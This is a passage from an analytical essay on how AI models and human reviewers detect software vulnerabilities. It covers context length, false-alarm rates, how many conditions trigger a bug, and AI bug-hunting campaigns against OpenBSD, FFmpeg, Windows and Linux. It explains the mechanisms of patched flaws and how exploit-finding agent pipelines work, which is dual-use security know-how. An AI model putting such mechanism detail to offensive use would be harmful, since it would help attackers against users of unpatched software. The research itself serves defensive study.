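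Cutting the code into pieces also produced more false alarms, mostly because the pieces lacked context. For example, all the models flagged a line that put a user's input into a database query, although code outside the piece had already made the input safe. Pieces of 500 characters, about half a typical function, worked best for most models on the script flaws, but the GPT-4 models did best with 6,500 characters on flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted directory.

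These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones handle long inputs better. The position effect also doesn't seem to hold within single functions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, found that a flaw's position within a function had no significant effect. It also found higher detection rates in longer functions, which fits Lan and colleagues' finding that the vulnerable functions hardest to learn were often short.

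Supplying more context has so far had disappointing results, though it should help if missing context causes the errors. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports no consistent gain in accuracy from adding the code of calling and called functions. In one set of 12 comparisons, only three differences were statistically significant, and all three favored less context. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the changed lines, the models caught 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse as Kumar added more of the surrounding code. The briefings in HoF-Bench raised recall only from 51.9% to 54.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

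Still, Risse and colleagues showed that a function often can't be judged without context. A fixed bundle of extra code supplies the missing fact but also adds text to search, so it can ease one kind of size problem while worsening the other. Agents that look up what they need may avoid some of this added text, as OpenAI's results with GPT-5 suggest.

### Human reviewers and large changes

Human reviewers have similar problems. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. The researchers swapped the two files about half the time. One bug was a condition that left out a boundary case, and 34 of 56 developers found it when it was in the first file, compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the difference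 was smaller and not statistically significant. On average, developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

The files were short and the bugs self-contained, so the result is about reviewers' attention rather than the difficulty of following a path through the code. It also suggests that reviewers' failure to notice a bug is sometimes a poor measure of how hard the bug is, because the same bug can be easy or hard to find depending on where its file appears in an alphabetical list.

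The effect is harder to measure in practice. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds in a 20-file change are about a fifth of those in a two-file change. Yet files listed later were only slightly more likely to need a bug fix afterwards, at 61.5% for the thirtieth file and 56.7% for the first. The bug-fix rate didn't rise steadily with the size of the change and was lowest for changes to about ten files.

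That study's measure of missed bugs is crude. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a commit to that file whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". More than half of all files met this test, which suggests that it also counts a lot of routine work as missed bugs.

The amount of code a reviewer must read is different from the amount of context needed to spot a flaw in it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when the change covered more directories. They also did much better with flaws recognizable from a few lines. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 65 of 82 incorrect calculations,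 but only 3 of 65 cases in which a program used a resource after releasing it, which requires following the resource through the program to recognize.

The proportions aren't true detection rates, because the researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments for security terms and the missed ones through the project's bug tracker. The terms included the names of several dangerous functions, which made catches involving those functions easy to find. Still, the contrast is large and fits the view that long paths are hard for people as well as models.

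*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that AI reviewers had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.80 on small changes but only 0.04 to 0.07 on changes of more than 50 lines. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of size because the benchmark mixed short artificial examples with much longer real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 on the artificial examples and 0.07 on the real ones, so the gap could come from size, realism or the way the researchers labeled real bugs.

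### False alarms in a large program

Searching a program piece by piece preserves recall, but false alarms accumulate. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is faulty, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it will raise about 100 false alarms and find 0.9 real bugs. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector classifies about 99% of functions correctly.

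Measured false-alarm rates are often much higher than 1%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models on about as many clean code samples as vulnerable ones. The last column of the table applies the models' false-alarm rates to the program with 10,000 functions.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 9.7% | 970 |
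| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15.3% | 1,530 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36.1% | 3,610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 45.8% | 4,580 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because there were just 72 clean samples and most functions in a real program may be easier to recognize as clean than code chosen for a security test. But the false-alarm rate would have to be many times lower before anyone could use these models to scan a large program without further checks. On a balanced test, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate looks excellent, since almost 99% of its alarms are real.

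Repeated passes make the problem worse if reviewers check everything that any pass reports. If the passes are independent, a detector that finds a bug half the time will find it at least once in four passes 94% of the time, but a 1% false-alarm rate rises to 3.9%, or about 390 false alarms in the example.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real bugs and rejects 99% of the false alarms, the 100 false alarms fall to one, while the average number of real finds falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. This works only if the second check doesn't share the detector's mistakes. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* describes clean samples that every model flagged, so some false alarms may remain however many models are used.

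The detectors in HoF-Bench used repeated checks by a model and reported only three or four distinct findings for every CVE they found. That ratio would be higher in a search of a whole program, because every benchmark task supplied files with a known vulnerability. With the briefing, the detectors produced about 1.7 findings per task that didn't match the CVE. At that rate, 1,000 similar groups of files would give people about 1,700 such findings to examine, though some might be real bugs that nobody has reported. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that most reports from detectors searching whole projects were false, and that shallow reasoning across functions was a main cause. Long paths across functions can therefore lead to false alarms as well as missed bugs.

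In the example with one faulty function, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds only 0.1 real finds on average, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% leaves about one false alarm instead of 100. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester has to run the detector on about 30,000 clean functions without a single false alarm. The "clean" labels in current datasets aren't reliable enough for this, so in practice somebody has to check the alarms directly.

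## Rare combinations of conditions in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Some bugs escape notice for decades even though the code involved is short. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them among the bugs that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in widely used programs. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the other was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to decode video. The developers have since fixed both. The OpenBSD bug lasted 27 years, although *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports that it was in a single routine of 179 lines. Both bugs take effect only under conditions that almost never occur by chance.

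### A number that counts as both before and after

When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver confirms which bytes have arrived so that the sender can resend any that were lost. At first, a receiver could only confirm everything up to a certain byte. Selective acknowledgment, an extension proposed in 1996, lets it also confirm bytes beyond a gap. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998.

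The sending computer keeps a list of "holes", stretches of bytes that the receiver hasn't confirmed. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, covering bytes 11 to 14. When a confirmation for another range of bytes arrives, OpenBSD first shrinks or deletes any holes that the range covers. If the range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, there must be a new gap in between, so OpenBSD then adds a hole to the end of the list.

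The routine had two weaknesses. It checked that the end of the confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. The missing check was usually harmless, since confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. The routine also attached each new hole to the last hole on the list. If it had just deleted the only hole, it had nothing to attach the new one to, and the computer crashed.

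The crash looks impossible at first because no ordinary number can meet both conditions for the start of the range. The range has to start at or before the beginning of the only hole to delete that hole. It also has to start after the highest confirmed byte, which comes later than the hole, to add a new one.

However, the numbers that identify bytes wrap around like the hours on a clock, as the 32-bit message length did in the earlier overflow example. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD in effect goes the shorter way around the clock. If the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 3 o'clock, a range that starts at 8 o'clock meets both conditions. It counts as before 1, because going from 1 to 8 takes seven hours forward but only five back, and as after 3, because going from 3 to 8 takes only five hours forward but seven back.

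The shorter-way rule works for genuine byte numbers because they are always less than half the clock apart. Without the missing check, an attacker could send a start value on the far side of the clock, about 2 billion away. OpenBSD would then delete the only hole, try to attach a new one to it, and crash.

Random testing is unlikely to produce such a value. The start value must fall in a band no wider than about the distance from the start of the hole to the highest confirmed byte. If that distance is 10,000 bytes, at most about one in 430,000 random start values will work. The list must also contain exactly one hole when the message arrives. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026), thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice.

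OpenBSD's patch (2026) addresses both weaknesses. It rejects ranges that start too early, and it checks that a last hole exists before attaching another. According to a comment in the old code, the last hole always existed, so a reviewer who trusted the comment would have had no reason to check. Check Point Research had examined this list in 2019 and reported that an attacker could slow OpenBSD down by making it very long. The developers responded by limiting the list to 128 holes, but the other flaw remained until the 2026 patch.

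### Five million runs of a faulty line

The FFmpeg bug affects H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs the pixels of the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of the slice number for every position.

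Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. FFmpeg initially fills the table with this number to mark that each position doesn't belong to a slice yet. Positions just outside the frame keep the value because they never belong to a slice. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. This mismatch doesn't matter for normal videos, which have only a handful of slices per frame.

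At the edge of a frame, the decoder compares the current slice's number with the entry for the nonexistent block next to it. Slice numbers start at zero.

| Slices in the frame | Number of the last slice | Entry outside the frame | Same slice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 65,535 | No |
| 1,000 | 999 | 65,535 | No |
| 65,536 | 65,535 | 65,535 | Yes, wrongly |

In the last case, FFmpeg treats the nonexistent block as real and writes outside the memory reserved for the frame. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, since an attacker can write only a few bytes this way. FFmpeg began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, but this became a vulnerability only when developers reorganized the code in 2010.

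Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A slice can have the number that triggers the bug, 65,535, only if the same frame already contains 65,535 other slices, so nearly all the runs must have involved much smaller numbers. If every run had instead used a random number from the 65,536 possible values, about 76 of them would have used 65,535. Five million runs that are so similar provide little more evidence than a few hundred.

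Programmers often judge their tests by line coverage, which is the share of lines that the tests run. A line counts as covered after one run, whatever values it used. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision in the program to come out both ways during testing. Ordinary videos meet this requirement too, because some neighboring blocks are in the same slice and others aren't. So the tests can reach 100% on both measures without triggering the bug.

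Many fuzzers also use coverage to guide their search. When an input makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't, they keep it and change it further. A frame with 50,000 slices runs the same lines as one with 500, so coverage gives these fuzzers no sign that they are getting closer to the bug.

### How many conditions failures need

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has studied the interaction order of the bugs behind real software failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes. That bug has an interaction order of two because it depends on two conditions.

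Kuhn and colleagues gathered data from several kinds of software. One earlier study covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Of 342 software-related recalls, 109 had enough information to work out what triggered the failure. All but three of these failures needed only one or two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. When a report was unclear, the researchers counted every condition that might have mattered, so the true maximum may be lower. They also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and found a similar pattern.

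Failures in the products already on sale or in use needed fewer conditions than failures in the projects still under development. The researchers had expected the opposite, since testing should already have removed the easy bugs from finished products.

If no bug needs more than a few conditions, testers can cover every combination that could trigger one. A device with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10²⁰ possible configurations, but there are only 48,450,000 ways to choose four settings and a value for each, and a single test covers 4,845 of them. The theoretical minimum is about 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 would be enough in practice. The same limit would help easy-to-hard generalization, because a detector trained on bugs with one or two conditions wouldn't have to extrapolate very far.

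#### Bugs that nobody has triggered

These studies count only failures that people noticed and explained. Suppose each condition holds in one run out of ten, independently of the others. A bug that needs three conditions will almost certainly appear within a million runs. One that needs six has a 63% chance of appearing, and one that needs eight has a 1% chance. Even if all three kinds of bug were equally common, a list of observed failures would contain few that need eight conditions.

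*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) provides some support for this concern. Its model reproduces the observed pattern from assumptions about how many conditions a program's decisions contain and how many combinations testing has covered. The pattern may therefore depend on past testing as well as on the bugs themselves.

The best reply comes from programs small enough for testers to try every input. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests covering all combinations of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is good evidence that bugs requiring more than six conditions are rare in such programs, but weaker evidence about an operating system, where nobody can try every input.

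#### Rare values and long sequences

Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose variables take a small number of values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The two bugs that Mythos Preview found fall outside these limits. In OpenBSD, the start value can be any of about 4.3 billion numbers, and the bug occurs only if earlier messages have left exactly one hole on the list.

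The FFmpeg bug arguably has an interaction order of only one, because any frame with 65,536 slices triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues also assign an interaction order of one to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed to convert a number when the rocket moved sideways faster than its predecessor. A bug with a low interaction order can therefore still be hard to trigger, because a single condition can be extremely rare.

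When a variable has many possible values, testers usually divide them into groups and try one from each. This works only if the values in each group behave alike. A tester who puts all slice numbers above 100 into one group will probably miss the FFmpeg bug, while one who notices that the table has 16-bit entries might test 65,535 separately. Choosing the right groups can take much of the insight needed to find the bug by reading the code.

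When researchers tested planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft with all pairs of input values, they found more than 80% of two types of planning error, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. Failures can also come from a complex series of events. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the Mars Pathfinder, whose critical processes blocked one another.

### Bugs that depend on the order of events

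Many programs divide their work into threads to do several things at once. The operating system switches between threads in an order that can differ from run to run, and some bugs appear only in certain orders. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) measures the difficulty of such a bug by its depth, the smallest number of ordering requirements that is enough to trigger it.

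A bug has depth 1 if it appears whenever one thread uses an object before another thread has created it. In a typical bug of depth 2, one thread checks whether an object exists and then uses it, and the program fails if another thread deletes the object in between. This bug has depth 2 because the check has to come before the deletion and the use has to come after it.

Burckhardt and colleagues designed a scheduler that chooses the order of the threads in a way that favors bugs of low depth. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. For a bug of depth d, it also picks d − 1 random moments at which it lowers the priority of whichever thread is running. In a program with n threads and k steps in total, the chance of finding a given bug of depth d in one run is at least

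1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

The factor 1/n is the chance that a particular thread gets the lowest priority. Each further ordering requirement may need a change of priority at one exact step, which has a chance of 1/k. For a program with 2 threads and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is:

| Depth | Chance per run, at least | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
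| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 |

Each additional requirement makes the guarantee 1,000 times weaker. Real programs can have millions of steps, but the researchers reduced k by counting only the steps at which threads coordinate. In practice, the scheduler also did better than the guarantee, often because there were several ways to trigger the same bug. The scheduler found previously unknown bugs in Mozilla's browser and in Internet Explorer.

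*Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to groups of computers that exchange messages. If there are n events, of which at most w can happen in any order relative to one another, the chance of finding a bug of depth d is at least 1 / (w² · n^(d−1)). The exponent d−1 is the same as in the original method, so depth has much the same effect. This result partly fills the gap that the NIST studies left for sequences of events.

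The work on depth also shows that the rarity of a bug depends on how one tests for it. Burckhardt and colleagues describe a bug of depth 1 that appears only if one thread finishes m + 2 steps before the other starts. A scheduler that flips a coin at every step has a 1 in 2^(m+2) chance of producing this order, or about 1 in 5 × 10³⁰ when m = 100. Their own scheduler finds the bug in half of all runs.

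Neither measure limits how complex a bug can be. The scheduler's guarantee becomes useless at high depth, and Burckhardt and colleagues rely on bugs in practice being "not adversarial". They expect most bugs to have a low depth because accidental mistakes usually involve only a few instructions, which isn't necessarily true of deliberate flaws.

### What a learner can infer from one condition at a time

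The program mentioned earlier crashes only when a message is very long (A) and the connection closes early (B). It is the smallest example on which additive models fail. Each training case includes at most one of these conditions.

| A | B | Crash? | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (not in training) | 0 |

An additive model predicts c + a·A + b·B. The first row requires c = 0, the second then requires a = 0, and the third requires b = 0. The model fits all the training cases but predicts no crash in the fourth row, where the program crashes.

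Adding an interaction term g·A·B doesn't help, because the three training rows fit equally well whether g is 0 or 1. A correct program would produce the same rows, so no method that uses only these results can distinguish the two programs.

These cases would even satisfy condition coverage, which requires each condition to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Combination coverage instead measures the share of input-value combinations that the tests include. The three training cases include three of the four combinations of A and B. Under a NIST rule, tests are certain to run every branch if the share of combinations they include and the smallest share that runs any one branch add up to more than 1. A branch that needs both conditions runs for a quarter of the combinations, so the sum here is exactly 1 and the tests may miss that branch.

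### Why a reader may not need to see the combination

A detector that reads code has more information than the table of results provides. If the program contains an instruction to crash when A and B both hold, the detector can predict the crash without having seen it happen. It only needs to have learned what "and" means, which it can do by training on other programs.

The probability of triggering a bug can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the bug is to find by reading the code. Suppose a program crashes when the user enters the number 8,391,027,465. Random testing with ten-digit numbers would need billions of attempts, but anyone who reads the line that checks for this number will see the problem. Conversely, a long formula that contains a mistake may give wrong answers in a tenth of all runs and still look correct to every reader.

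To find the FFmpeg bug by reading the code, a reader has to combine three facts that are each simple: 65,535 marks an empty position, the slice counter has no upper limit, and the program compares the two numbers to decide whether blocks belong together. The reader can then work out whether the counter can reach 65,535 without searching through billions of videos, whereas a tester has to trigger one very rare condition. The number of facts that a reader has to combine may be a better measure of difficulty for AI reviewers than interaction order or the probability of a failure.

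Finding the right facts can still be difficult. If a program has 1,000 facts that might matter, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A good reader concentrates on facts about the same variable, or on assumptions that another part of the code might break, rather than trying every combination. It is harder to say whether training on easy bugs teaches this judgment.

#### What models noticed in the OpenBSD routine

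Two security companies gave other models the OpenBSD code soon after Anthropic's announcement, and the results show which facts the models tended to miss. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each read the code eight times. When given the whole file, the models named the faulty routine as their main finding in only one of the 40 readings. When given just the routine, they mentioned one component of the flaw, apparently the unchecked start value, in 32 of the 40 readings, and the missing last hole in nearly as many. They mentioned the third component, apparently the wraparound, in only four readings, and in one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe.

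*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) reports a similar test by AISLE with eight models, most of them small or open. One model recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it. DeepSeek R1 noticed that the last hole might be missing, but considered and dismissed the wraparound. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts revealed too much about how the flaw works, so the one complete success may overstate what the model could have found alone.

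These results count against the idea that a reader who notices the parts will easily derive the combination. In most of the readings in Semgrep's test, the models identified two of the three parts in a routine short enough to read at once. But the results don't show that combining facts was the obstacle. The models may not have worked out what the comparison does with numbers that are 2 billion apart, in which case they were missing one of the parts. Or they may have failed to combine facts they had, if they identified the comparison as a standard technique that is correct for real byte numbers but didn't work out that the unchecked start value makes it unsafe.

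The evidence has other limits. Semgrep scored the components partly by looking for keywords, and both companies sell security products. The test is also weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Mythos Preview did find the flaw, although it could run the program to check its ideas and Anthropic let it make about a thousand attempts.

### An experiment that would separate rarity from complexity

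Researchers could test the two explanations of the OpenBSD results by asking a model about each part separately. For example, they could give it two numbers 2 billion apart and ask what the comparison returns. If the model gets each part right but misses the bug in the full routine, it has trouble combining the facts.

To test easy-to-hard generalization, researchers would plant bugs that need one or two conditions to trigger, train a detector on them, and test it on bugs that need three to six. The programs in both groups should be equally long and contain the same kinds of mistake. Otherwise, a drop in performance could come from program size or an unfamiliar kind of mistake. The training set should also include correct programs that contain the same conditions, so that the detector can't succeed just by counting them.

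The experiment would also have to vary the interaction order and the probability of a failure separately. With independent conditions, this is simple to arrange:

| Conditions needed | Bug appears in 1 of 100 runs | Bug appears in 1 of 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Each condition holds in 1 of 10 runs | Each holds in 1 of 1,000 runs |
| Six | Each holds in about 46 of 100 runs | Each holds in 1 of 10 runs |

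If detection depends mainly on how many conditions a reader has to combine, the detector will do worse in the second row and about equally well in both columns. If it depends on how often a failure occurs, the detector will do worse in the right column. A detector that reads code well but can't run programs should show the first pattern, while a fuzzer should show the second. If performance declines gradually from two conditions to six, we could also estimate it for bugs that need seven, as long as they involve the same kinds of mistake.

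Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a detector on bugs requiring few conditions and tests it on bugs requiring more. Such an experiment would take fairly little effort, because the experimenters would create the bugs themselves and could confirm each one by running the program with all its conditions met, then with each condition removed one at a time.

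## Search campaigns of 2025 and 2026 that check findings by running the program

Running a program with a sanitizer can confirm real flaws as well as planted ones, including flaws that experts have long overlooked. Several companies have built large searches around this check, and some of the flaws they found were more than a decade old.

### A crash as a one-sided label

A sanitizer's report is as reliable for a subtle invalid write as for an obvious one. Once a search has found a hard bug, developers can add it to the detector's training data. They can then correct the detector's mistakes on hard cases directly, instead of relying on it to generalize from easy ones.

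The check also makes an unreliable searcher useful. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. The correct report could be lost among hundreds of wrong ones, but the check lets a computer discard every report whose input doesn't trigger a fault.

Runs without a crash, by contrast, can't prove that code has no bugs. After n such runs on randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of inputs of the same kind cause a crash. For five million runs, the number that failed to expose the FFmpeg bug, that limit is about 1 in 1.7 million. But an attacker needs only one input that triggers a bug, and can choose one unlike any in the tests.

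The same limit applies to repaired code. If a repaired program correctly handles the input that exposed the bug, this shows only that the repair works for that input. Training data built from crashes also leaves out flaws that never cause a crash, such as most missing permission checks.

### The Claude Mythos Preview campaign

The search that found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs followed a simple procedure, which Carlini and colleagues describe:

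1. The model ranks a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Separate agents each concentrate on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked ones, so that they don't all find the same bug. Their instructions amount to a request to find a security vulnerability.
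3. Each agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it, repeating this as often as necessary. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates it.
4. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes valid bugs that would hardly ever matter.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

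Anthropic also compared models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one run per entry point. It graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. The comparison is good evidence of progress because all three models had the same targets and the same number of attempts. It doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many of the entry points lead to a flaw.

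The confirmed reports were very reliable. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate of false reports could still be almost 3%. The result also reflects the whole process, including the sanitizer, rather than the model's unaided judgment.

Anthropic paid security experts to examine 198 reports from Mythos Preview by hand. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that such figures leave out how often the model flagged correct code before any filtering. This omission matters little in practice for memory errors, because a sanitizer can reject the false alarms with little effort. It matters more for flaws that no tool can confirm,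 and for anyone assessing the model's own judgment.

Outsiders could initially check very little of the campaign because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed reports, which will let it prove later that it had them when it published the fingerprints.

### Old flaws in Windows, Linux, NGINX and PHP

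Microsoft's search system, codenamed MDASH, divides the work among more than 100 specialized agents that run on several models. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), some agents propose flaws, others argue for and against each proposal, and a last group tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. Running the program is an easy way to check a proposed flaw only once somebody has made it possible to run the suspicious code, which can take a lot of preparation. For the part of Windows that manages log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote an extension that can construct suitable files, because the models didn't know the format's internal rules well enough.

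In May 2026, Microsoft announced 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with MDASH in Windows networking and authentication code. In one, a service copied a record but not the separate block of memory it pointed to, so two parts of the program each treated the block as their own and both released it. The relevant code was spread over six files, and the best clue was another place in the program where the programmers had handled such a copy correctly. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft didn't publish how many candidates it examined to find the 16.

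Microsoft's researchers later used MDASH on parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their 59 bug reports led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes, according to Zhang (2026) in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. The researchers also built eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that one researcher and one intern did the work in three months. The flaws were more than eight years old on average, and three were over 20.

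Any search of existing code will mostly find long-lived bugs, because the short-lived ones are already gone. These ages therefore don't by themselves show that the flaws were unusually hard to find, even though *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) found that kernel bugs stay hidden for only 2.1 years on average. If developers fix nine out of ten bugs after a month and the tenth survives for 20 years, the average lifetime is about 2.1 years, but the bugs present on any given day are almost ten years old on average. An average age of eight years is thus compatible with a search that picks surviving bugs at random.

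Old bugs may also be in code that nobody reads. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes AI tools finding defects in drivers for decades-old hardware that hardly anyone uses. A bug's age is better evidence that it was hard to find if the program is heavily used. A flaw in the web server NGINX went unnoticed from 2015 until autumn 2026, when an AI tool called Xint and several research teams found it independently. ITPro also mentions a flaw in the programming language PHP that lasted almost 15 years.

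The NGINX flaw comes from a subtraction whose result is too small for the program to store, so it wraps around to a very large number. This is the reverse of the overflow in the earlier server example. A flaw with a textbook mechanism can therefore go unnoticed in important software for a decade. That is encouraging for a detector trained on easy bugs, because it may only have to recognize a familiar mechanism in a less obvious place.

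#### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

For a larger search of Linux in October 2026, figures are available for the candidates as well as the successes, which is rare. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an unreleased model found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the system, at a cost of $1.2 million. Agents first selected about 7% of the kernel's code to examine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), a second group of agents read this code and listed 2,308 possible bugs, and a third group triggered 1,724 of them, or 75%.

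According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of the other 584, or about 18, came from incorrect analysis by the model. Failure to reproduce a bug is therefore a poor reason to label the code as clean, even when someone has already said where to look.

A successful exploit can also produce a wrong label. In an early run, agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw than the one the agent was meant to test. Those 20 exploits did take over the machine, but in a training set built from these results, a tenth of the labels would have pointed to the wrong code. OpenAI then added a separate check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

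The same project shows that a finished search reveals little about the flaws that remain in the code. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that in July the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 flaws of this kind for about $514,000. Three months later, the newer model found more than five times as many for a little over twice the money. Some of the additional flaws could be in new code, but most were probably already there in July.

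### Recall on flaws that somebody already knew

To measure recall, researchers need a list of flaws that doesn't depend on the detector. They can plant flaws or check whether a new search rediscovers known ones.

The US defense research agency DARPA planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between fully automated systems that ended in August 2025. The programs had 54 million lines of code in total. DARPA says the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The figure of 63 sometimes given with the 54 is DARPA's count of challenges, not flaws. The teams also found 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, but nobody knows how many more the programs contained.

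Microsoft tested MDASH on an unpublished driver that it uses in job interviews, and on old versions of two Windows components with known flaws. The security company Forescout examined ten programs that connect industrial, medical and other devices to networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes the November 2026 results.

| Search | Known flaws | Found | Recall |
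|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA contest, all teams combined | 70 planted | 54 | 77% |
| MDASH, interview driver | 21 planted | 21 | 100% |
| MDASH, Windows log files | 28 past cases | 27 | 96% |
| MDASH, Windows networking | 7 past cases | 7 | 100% |
| Forescout | 82 from earlier research | 33 | 40% |

The DARPA figure combines every team's finds, so it overstates what a typical system could do alone. An interview exercise has to be solvable by a human candidate, which limits how hard its flaws can be. Microsoft built its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes, which may have helped with the old Windows cases. The company warns that these results don't predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find.

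Forescout's 40% is probably more typical of a cheap search with generally available models. The company used Claude models and 32 scanning rules that its researchers had written using records from earlier investigations. The models cost at most about $2,300. Of 312 distinct candidates, testing and review confirmed 99, and 66 of those were new. The system was best at finding memory errors and worse at finding flaws in logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict.

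Schneier and Lie expected models to do worse on medical and industrial software because it differs from the popular open-source code in their training data. Forescout's result fits this prediction, but the small budget could also explain the result. MDASH's high recall on private Windows code counts against a simple version of the prediction, although that system was much more elaborate and had extensions written by experts.

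### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

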